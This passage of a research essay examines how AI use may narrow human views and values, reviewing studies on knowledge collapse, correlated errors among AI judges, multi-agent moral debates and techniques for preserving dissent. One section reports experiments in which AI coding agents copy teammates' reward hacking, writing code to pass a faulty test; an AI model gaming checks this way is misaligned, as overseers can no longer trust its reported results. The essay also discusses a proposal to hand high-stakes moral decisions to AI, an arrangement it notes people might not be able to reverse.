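One alternative explanation is that different people started using the site. To test this, the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users over time and accounted for differences between them. All six diversity measures pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not. People may also have used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for different kinds of task, though the researchers doubt that this explains the large difference in moral and political concepts. Some users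 may have left for rival chatbots, but the releases of those chatbots did not coincide with the switches.

It is harder to rule out that the new versions simply behaved differently. If a new version is better at programming or refuses more political questions, the same people will ask it for different things, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. Knowing when the switches happened isn't enough to distinguish this from a feedback loop.

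The study also measured what people talked about rather than what they thought. Ana and Lena, for example, would both mention age, organs and fairness even though they disagree about the rule. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and propose randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### When typical answers are cheap

People could also lose knowledge because they stop looking for it. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth finding.

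In Peterson's simulation, knowledge follows something like a bell curve, with typical ideas in the middle and rare ones at the ends. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for an idea from the whole curve, pay less for one from an AI, or do nothing. The AI supplies only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. Public knowledge is the 100 most recent ideas, and people earn more for an idea that brings public knowledge closer to the full curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes the current range of public knowledge is all there is.

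The gap between public knowledge and the full curve runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they don't overlap. It was 0.09 when AI ideas cost as much as others, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times as large.)

These results depend on some strong assumptions. An AI that stops at 0.75 standard deviations from the mean leaves out more than 40 percent of the curve, and the effect was minimal when the cutoff was two standard deviations. Without new generations, public knowledge lost its extremes but did not keep narrowing. The damage was also smaller when people learned quickly that rare ideas had become valuable.

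The assumption about generations is perhaps the most realistic of these. If a chatbot never mentions a lottery, the current members of a hospital committee may still remember the idea, but their successors might not know it was ever an option.

Peterson also asked several models of the time what human well-being depends on. Their answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and al-Ghazali, one of the most influential Islamic philosophers, 62 times. The answers became much more varied when the question asked for thinkers from a particular region. The models could still supply less common answers, but users had to know what to ask for.

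### Who will supply independent views?

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to you and finding it yourself takes 0.2 worth of effort, while asking a chatbot takes none. You will ask the chatbot as long as it is right more than 80 percent of the time. But as more people do this, fewer of them discover anything the chatbot can learn from, and its answers go out of date as the world changes. When its accuracy has fallen to 80 percent, asking is no better than finding the answer yourself, so people stop switching, and everyone is no better off than if the chatbot did not exist.

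Alan Rogers described this paradox in 1988 for people who copy one another. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reproduced it in simulations with an AI that learns from the whole population. According to Le, people can escape the paradox if they check the AI's answers and, when one fails, find out for themselves.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion using an economic model in which people who work something out for themselves also add to shared knowledge, but nobody rewards them for it. AI advice about their own situation makes the effort less worthwhile. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, shared knowledge eventually disappears. The paper cites evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers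 answer one another's questions, and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. These declines don't yet show that people know less. Wright and colleagues also found that the claims language models make have become more varied, which is the opposite of what a steady collapse would produce.

### From beliefs to values

In all these models, people can discover the truth with some effort. The loop may be weaker for values, because someone who trusts a chatbot about survival rates need not trust it about whether age should matter. But the forces that limit the damage may be weaker too. In Rogers' paradox, the chatbot stops getting worse because people turn away from it when its mistakes harm them too much. In Peterson's simulation, people look for rare ideas because these bring large rewards. But mistaken moral views may do their holders no harm, as Larks warned about the long reflection,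 and people are seldom rewarded for reviving a forgotten moral argument.

The lock-in model is also optimistic in assuming that people keep taking measurements the AI can't affect. The closest thing to a measurement of an age rule's fairness may be Ana's own sense of what is fair, and years of conversations with a chatbot could change that. She would then have no private estimate left to contradict the consensus.

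No study seems to have followed people's values through several rounds of this loop. The case that the loop could make a consensus on values last therefore rests mostly on models of factual beliefs, along with weak evidence about the topics people discuss.

### Could the consensus last?

Competition between AI models could keep several views in circulation. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel (2025) split the same training data among different numbers of language models, then trained them on AI output for ten rounds. More models gave better results in the long run. However, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across AI companies did not restore the variety of ideas lost through AI use. The results may differ because Hodel gave each model a different part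 of the data, while real companies train on much of the same text.

Competing models could also learn from different people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulated 5,000 users who chose among four similar models by how well each fit their politics. Each model then learned from its own users. Small initial differences between the models grew into lasting ones when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. This would prevent a single consensus, but it could produce several, each with its own feedback loop between a model and its users.

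Developers can also change what they train a model to do, which is easier than changing the outlook of a whole society. But they have to notice the problem first, and users who have come to share a model's view will probably rate its answers highly.

Correcting the training data can also go wrong. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a majority and a minority who rely on the same AI. In this model, if the majority is twice as large as the minority but has more than 80 percent of the weight in training, the AI makes the population's beliefs less accurate. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the two groups are moderately separated. If the AI updates very quickly, almost no choice of weights works across all the situations the researchers consider. Several local systems, each trained on what one community knows best, do better in the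 model.

Finally, some people will disagree with their AI. In the lock-in model with 100 people and trust factors of 0.11, the population escapes a false consensus if 18 people ignore the AI, because the left side of the condition falls from 1.21 to 0.99. Stubborn members can also prevent agreement in groups of AI agents. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making up to 10 percent of the agents stubborn cut one small model's rate of consensus from 91 to 17 percent.

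People who decide independently may help less if the next model doesn't learn from them. In the age rule example, suppose these people stop posting online and rating chatbots' answers. Each new model then learns only from the remaining users, and support for the rule among them climbs toward 100 percent, as it did when nobody decided independently.

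## Do groups of AI models deliberate any better?

If people stop supplying independent views, some may want to have several AI models debate one another instead. Five models discussing the hospital's age rule would not get tired, defer to the chief surgeon or worry about their careers. Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that companies increasingly use AI models, often several at once, to judge the output of other AI systems. Researchers also use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. Some writers would even give AI much of the work of moral reflection.

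### The case for handing over moral reflection

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. AI could become more virtuous than people because developers can choose its aims, whereas evolution shaped ours without regard to morality. It could also be much better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to make them when technology is changing too quickly for human debate.

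Bentham's Bulldog wants this AI to change its priorities in response to good moral arguments rather than preserve today's values, which may contain serious mistakes. It might discover moral truths if there are any. If there are none, it should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future with no such guidance would achieve less than a tenth as much as the compromise. Both guesses depend on the assumption, shared by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value.

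The proposal has six conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, and it should be good at philosophy and interested in finding moral truths. It should be willing to keep revising its values, but its preferences should be coherent and change only for good reasons. It should be far more intelligent than people before it makes most decisions, and it should first have a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company.

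These conditions rule out any handover soon, since Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are not coherent enough. The main difficulty is still how people would notice a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to electing representatives, but voters can remove a representative and might not be able to remove AI systems that control the law. Philosophical ability is also hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI surpasses the best of them, but if it reached a conclusion most of them rejected, they might not be able to tell whether it was an insight or an error. Other AI models might be the only ones able to follow the argument, so it matters whether they would make the same mistake.

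### Do models make different mistakes?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges were wrong about the same things. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for correlated errors, ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and a thousand to fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate leading models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. A panel of more accurate models may therefore be worse at catching its members' remaining mistakes, even though they make fewer.

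Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling models makes their answers more truthful. They asked five models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events, and collected 25 answers from each model. None of their five ways of combining the 125 answers was consistently more accurate than asking a model once. The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at identifying the true answer. They also tended to make the same choices when given a string of random characters and asked to pick A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so some of their agreement seems to come from shared tendencies rather than knowledge.

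Newer models have since overtaken the five open-source models, and there were only 35 expert questions. But Hossain and colleagues' findings suggest that better models don't remove the problem.

Polling can work on other kinds of questions. For each reasoning problem, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) started with 12 answers from one model and used agreement among different models to choose the best. On every benchmark not already nearly solved, this was the most successful method that did not rely on knowing the right answer. The researchers attribute its success to differences in the models' errors.

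The form of the question probably explains part of the contrast. If two of five models solve a math problem and the other three make different mistakes, the right answer gets the most votes. On a yes-or-no question, the three mistaken models all give the same answer and win. Even in mathematics, though, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models missed a problem, they settled on the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. A mathematician can still check that answer, but there is no such check for whether an age rule is fair.

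A panel could still be useful on questions of value if its members raised different considerations. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models from different companies on the same contested questions. In debates from the New York Times, 65.3 percent of people's main arguments appeared only once within a debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41 percent of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. The models' points were also more general and hedged. Newspaper editors usually look for contributors who will disagree, so the gap might be smaller if the human essays came from ordinary people. Still, a hospital that asked five models about the age rule might get much the same argument from all of them.

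### Models in the role of philosophers

In silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to a model and asks how that person would answer a question. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, did this for 277 professional philosophers. They gave each philosopher's specialties and education to seven models, one of which was a retrained version of another. The models then predicted the philosopher's positions on up to 100 questions, from the existence of God to capital punishment.

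On a typical question, the variance of the philosophers' real answers was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models' predictions. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the same answer for every philosopher. The models also exaggerated the differences between specialties. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' predictions, the average difference was 69 points. The models did worst in areas where personal values matter a great deal. Religion was the hardest area to predict, and questions about politics and capital punishment were also among the hardest.

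Part of this collapse may come from the researchers' settings, which made each model give its most likely answer every time. Suppose 60 percent of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view. A model that always gives its best guess will predict that they all accept it. Its predictions will show no disagreement, but they will be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a model that varied its guesses in the true proportions. The real philosophers also answered only 19 percent of the questions, mostly in areas they knew well, so the two sets of answers are not fully comparable.

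Changing the settings may not solve the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model may be able to describe how opinions divide and still fail to reproduce the division when it answers as one person at a time, so it may be better to ask a model directly what share of people hold each view. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It found that models preserved more of the variety in survey answers than a standard statistical method did, though they were still not accurate enough to replace a survey.

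The loss of variety would matter for Bentham's Bulldog's parliament, because an AI that assigned seats by simulating people might give nearly all the seats to the most common theory. It would be hard to show that the AI had left out a minority, since the seats are supposed to represent what people would think after ideal reflection, which nobody can observe.

### When models discuss moral dilemmas

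Models might raise more considerations by responding to one another. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues asked two or three copies of the same model to discuss an action for up to six rounds and agree on how acceptable it was. They tested six models and compared the groups' answers with those each model gave alone.

In dilemmas where someone must harm a person directly, such as by pushing them off a bridge, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. On average, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as when a model answered alone. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect.

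Groups of models shifted in the same direction as the human groups in Munich, but the cause seems to differ. There is evidence that people become more utilitarian in groups because they pay more attention to consequences. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so would do more good than harm. Llama 3.3 did too, but it also became more accepting of some actions with bad consequences, which looks more like a general rise in tolerance than concern for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But their table shows lower impartiality scores in groups for five of the six models, so this part of the explanation is doubtful.

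The members of these groups were copies of the same model, so they had no differences in knowledge or values to share. The shift must have come from the exchange itself, the request to agree, or the extra rounds of reasoning. A single model that reconsidered its own answer six times would be a useful comparison.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, tested different models on more ordinary problems. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that had divided readers most. In one, a woman was annoyed that her partner had accepted thanks for a family dinner paid for from their joint account. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame, usually in pairs.

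When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. In its debates with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 0.6 percent of the dilemmas, while Gemini changed on 41.2 percent. In its debates with Claude, GPT-4.1 changed on 3.1 percent and Claude on 28.2 percent.

The result was very different when the models took turns. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round almost 90 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when neither could see the other's answer. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to agree readily when the models take turns, but to resist changing its answer in the other format. In debates among all three models, more than 70 percent of the verdicts cleared the person who wrote the post when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. This effect disappeared when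 Claude spoke second.

Unlike the doctors in a cascade, the models had all seen the same evidence. An earlier answer might contain a good argument, but speaking order should not matter this much if the models weigh arguments on their merits.

The researchers also had another AI model label the values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, in each explanation. When models first disagreed and then reached a consensus, the overlap between their values grew by 30 to 60 percent, compared with only 6 to 17 percent in debates that ended without agreement. One model may have persuaded the other about what mattered, or a model that had already switched verdicts may have produced reasons to fit its new verdict. The researchers ran each debate only once, and all three models are now out of date.

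### Replaying human discussions

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared models and people directly. The human groups had discussed a well-known logic puzzle in which each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right answer is the cards showing the vowel and the odd number, but most people get it wrong at first.

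Shao recreated 100 of these groups with AI agents. Each agent started with the answer one human participant had given before the discussion. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in either its ordinary chat mode or its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering.

Some people never posted, which made the human groups look more divided than they were. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51 percent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the chat groups and 96 percent of the reasoning groups. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but adjusting for silent members in a different way gave nearly the same gaps.

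To find out how much of the agreement came from discussion, Shao also ran all 100 groups with the agents unable to see one another's messages.

| | Agreed on the right answer (%) | Agreed on a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26 | 5 |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 55 | 32 |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91 | 0 |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 88 | 12 |

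In chat mode, discussion doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but it increased the share that agreed on a wrong one about sevenfold. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly found the right answer without discussion, and talking led some groups away from it.

The reasoning agents may have recognized a famous puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 percent of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Someone who judged the groups by whether they agreed would have trusted them as much as before.

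In a small exploratory study by Shao, AI agents simulating a discussion of a moral question converged less than people did, although we might expect even more excess agreement where no fact stands in the way. Twenty people in a Japanese classroom, split into five groups, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had looked for a job and those who had not began with quite different opinions, but the gap between them shrank by 77 percent. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the gap shrank only about a third as much, and the agents were more resistant than people to changing their opinions, which had been assigned to them. In the third version, which kept reminding the agents of their opinions, it shrank about two-thirds as much.

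With 20 people and one run of each version, this result could easily be due to chance. But it is a reason not to correct for the models' bias by assuming that real people would disagree more. A simulated committee might exaggerate agreement on a logic puzzle but understate how much people can agree on hiring.

### How a bad example spreads

Models that work together can also pick up norms from one another without any argument. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit honest code anyway, report the faulty test, or break their instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

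When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of what each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to have copied the cheat both because they thought it was permitted and because it showed them how to pass. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied fell from 96 to 68 percent, which suggests that approval mattered, though most still copied. Rejected cheats also served as examples in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected work cheated anyway.

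Objections reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 when there were two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, however, every agent in these networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference mostly disappeared. The bad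 example seems to have changed what agents did in a particular setting more than it gave them a lasting disposition to cheat.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't tell how often this happens in ordinary work. Cheating on a test also doesn't show that an agent would change its mind about who should get a kidney. But these agents did change their behavior after seeing a teammate get away with cheating, which testing each agent alone would have missed. That is a problem for anyone who wants AI values to change only for good reasons.

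Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain this, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer who wants a group of models to resist bad examples would therefore have to test each new model in a group, including groups where the other models already behave badly.

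## What keeps useful disagreement alive?

In Vaid's teams of AI agents, warnings about cheating worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterward. Human groups also need to hear objections early, from someone the others take seriously. Several methods are meant to make this happen, but each suits a particular failure. A method that helps frightened members speak may do nothing for a group whose members have no doubts.

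### Writing judgments down first

The simplest remedy is for everyone to write down a judgment before anyone speaks. This prevents cascades, because there are no earlier choices to copy. It also leaves a record of how much the members disagreed at the start.

Recording a verdict is not enough, however. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, every participant submitted a private choice before the chat, but two-thirds of the groups without help failed to agree on the best candidate. Writing down a preference may also make people hold it more firmly, and they already tend to judge new information by whether it fits their preferences. Members should therefore record their reasons, doubts and any other options they can think of, so the group can discuss more than who is on which side.

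### Anonymous rounds

In the Delphi method, members answer a question privately and a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. They then answer again, usually over several rounds, and the coordinator combines the final answers statistically. The method keeps a group from deferring to its most senior member and protects dissenters from disapproval.

The review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) found that Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of people's separate judgments in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Against ordinary discussion, they did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. This is a good record for forecasts, but it doesn't show whether Delphi improves judgments about values.

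Anonymous members can still influence one another. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (2021) found that feedback about the level of agreement changed people's answers. When members were told that less than 75 percent of the group agreed, their opinions tended to shift away from the group's. A percentage contains no argument, so on a question of value the coordinator could circulate the reasons first and hold back the counts until the last round. The main drawback is that members can't question one another directly. A careless coordinator could also drop an unusual reason from the summary without anyone but its writer knowing.

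### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

If everyone on a committee agrees, private answers will only confirm it. The usual remedy is a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favored option. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Each participant believed she was discussing a compensation case with three other people, two of whom shared her view that the payment should be low. In some groups the third person argued for a high payment, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so only the participant's beliefs about the speaker differed.

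Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people produced when faced with a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Believing the argument was apparently not enough if the group knew that the advocate was playing a part. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't argue with someone who is pretending, and that a dissenter frees others to think for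 themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option. Confidence seems to be part of the explanation, perhaps because people become less sure of themselves when a colleague really disagrees. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups that had to pool their information to find the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same inferior choice hardly ever found the best candidate, and initial disagreement improved decisions.

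An assigned critic can still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. Of their 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. A committee should look for someone who really disagrees before it assigns a critic, even if that means inviting an outsider.

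### Separate groups that meet later

Janis recommended that a committee sometimes split into subgroups under different leaders and then meet to argue out their differences. This limits how far any one early opinion spreads, since one subgroup may raise an objection that another overlooks. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When groups estimated numbers at a live event, the largest gain in accuracy came from combining the estimates of several separate discussions. Zollman's simulated scientists also did better on hard problems when results spread slowly.

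A subgroup can also consist of people who agree. Although Sunstein proposed the law of group polarization, he defended like-minded groups as places where people whom others ignore or silence can develop their case. Suppose two former patients sit on a hospital committee, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of raising a certain objection in front of the surgeons. The committee then hears it 51 percent of the time. If each has an 80 percent chance of raising it when the two talk alone, at least one of them does so 96 percent of the time, and they can then present it to the committee together.

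Subgroups that never present their views to anyone else may become more extreme, as the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs did. A committee should therefore set the date of the joint meeting before it divides, and subgroups should bring their reasons to that meeting without first voting on a common position. If they vote first, their members may feel bound to defend the result, as negotiators would. Even with these precautions, a mistake that an outsider could have corrected quickly may last until the joint meeting.

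### AI that presents a range of answers

A chatbot could describe the range of reasonable views instead of recommending one answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 questions, with 1,208 American participants. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. An answer covered a view if the people who held that view rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. On gun control there were six views, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33, even if most people held one of those two.

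The eight models scored 0.39 on average, but 0.69 together when the researchers counted a view as covered if any model represented it. Consulting several models can therefore expose people to more views, though these eight together still missed almost a third. Models that people had judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views, perhaps because a bland centrist answer is unlikely to offend anyone but leaves a lot out. That comparison included only seven models, all now old.

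A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the chatbot's listed views that people support or consider defensible. If people hold five views on the age rule and a chatbot lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 0.8 but its validity is 0.5.

Even a fair list of considerations may not prevent uniform advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models usually discussed values on both sides of a clinical dilemma, yet their recommendations were highly consistent. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints when given the user's beliefs. Committee members could reduce both problems by asking models for considerations without a recommendation,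 before revealing their own opinions. This won't help if a model refuses to argue for a position, as most of the models in *POW* (2025) did for some political views.

The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry has proposed making "multiplicity" a principle of AI regulation, according to Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025). Chatbots would tell users that other answers exist and let them raise the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random. Users could also easily get a second opinion from another system. Getting a second opinion fits the result from pooling eight models, but raising the temperature looks less useful. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found that raising it had almost no effect on the variety of opinions across 100 open-ended questions. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives also had almost no effect.

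### Models for different communities

Developers could instead train models on the views of particular communities. One design, Modular Pluralism, adds such models to a general one so that minority views aren't lost in an average. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that its designers tested it mostly by detecting values automatically or comparing pairs of answers, so we don't know how many of people's views it would cover.

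Asking a general model to play a member of the community is cheaper, but it may not give the same result. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared interpersonal advice from models playing speakers of a language with advice the models gave in that language. The role-played advice favored confrontation more often.

Community models could also keep people away from objections. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk with AI assistants that expressed various opinions. Participants preferred assistants that agreed with them and rated those assistants as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. People who choose a model because it agrees with them will seldom hear an objection from it.

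Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes personal advisers that would challenge their users. If Lena says that every patient deserves an equal chance but always favors parents when she considers actual cases, her adviser would point this out and ask whether she wants to revise the principle or her judgments. The adviser would also have to judge whether a change in her values was real growth or a temporary lapse, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. The proposal is philosophical, and Lang does not test it on users.

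### Are several personas several advisers?

A single chatbot could also answer as several characters, such as a surgeon, a patient and a priest. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) recommends showing such personas side by side, and notes that researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic AI with automated measures or expert ratings instead of studying its users. It cites an experiment in which several AI agents with distinct stances shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. But this could mean that a group of agents is more persuasive, which wouldn't protect against a shared mistake.

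Giving a model personas widens the range of arguments it produces. In Yao's experiments, a single sentence assigning the model an occupation increased the variety of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods, and further demographic details added little. Detailed personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46 percent when each answered separately, but by only 15 percent when five personas talked together. It seems better to collect personas' answers before they talk, as it is with people.

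Different opinions can rest on the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Changing the prompts or the temperature did not solve the problem.

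Those were nine different models, and there is little reason to expect nine personas of one model to be more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different reasoning strategies to copies of one model did not fix correlated errors in competition mathematics. If the "surgeon" and "patient" personas rely on the same mistaken survival rate, the committee learns nothing new from their agreement. A committee can use personas to find arguments it has missed, but it shouldn't count the personas' votes.

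### AI that argues the other side

An AI system can play devil's advocate without the risk to career or friendships that a person might face. Córdova and colleagues tested an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The facilitator was not told which candidate was best. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate was 33 percent without AI and 57 percent with the facilitator, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group.

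The researchers did not test the devil's advocate separately, so the summaries or the encouragement may have produced most of the effect. The facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Unanimity is welcome when one candidate is clearly the best, but on a question of value the same facilitator might lead a group to agree too soon. The researchers leave open whether the facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

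In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups in which three "seniors" faced one "junior" whose role favored a different option. One AI system regularly posted its own counterarguments. The other also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

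| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was supposed to protect juniors but made them feel less safe. Some seniors ignored its messages because they came from a machine, so juniors saw the group dismiss arguments they had made. The counterarguments made the experience better for juniors, and one felt less alone in disagreeing. Only about 12 juniors used each system, and the groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time. An AI critic may therefore make dissenters more comfortable without giving them much influence.

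AI can also argue against people's views before they meet. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that took the opposite side shifted participants' opinions more than two other kinds of chatbot. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that people who defended their own side against an AI opponent softened their views and felt warmer toward those who disagreed. People who had to argue for the side they opposed reported less empathy on one measure than people who did a task without AI. It may be better to have the AI play the opponent than to ask members to do it.

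If such an opponent softens everyone's views, however, the group will have less disagreement left when it meets, so members should write down their original case first. AI agents could also voice views that are missing from the group. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) tests this only in simulations and lists a test in human discussions as a next step.

### Choosing between two values

Suppose the hospital committee must choose between saving the most years of life, which usually favors younger patients, and giving every patient an equal chance by lottery. Before talking to anyone or consulting AI, each member rates their preference from 0 (equal chances) to 10 (most years). They also write down their best reason, the strongest objection to it and any other option the committee should consider.

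A coordinator circulates the reasons and options without names or ratings. Members may then ask two different AI models what is missing, and the coordinator marks the AI-suggested additions so that nobody mistakes them for a colleague's view. Former patients also check the list, since they may know things about waiting for a kidney that neither model mentions.

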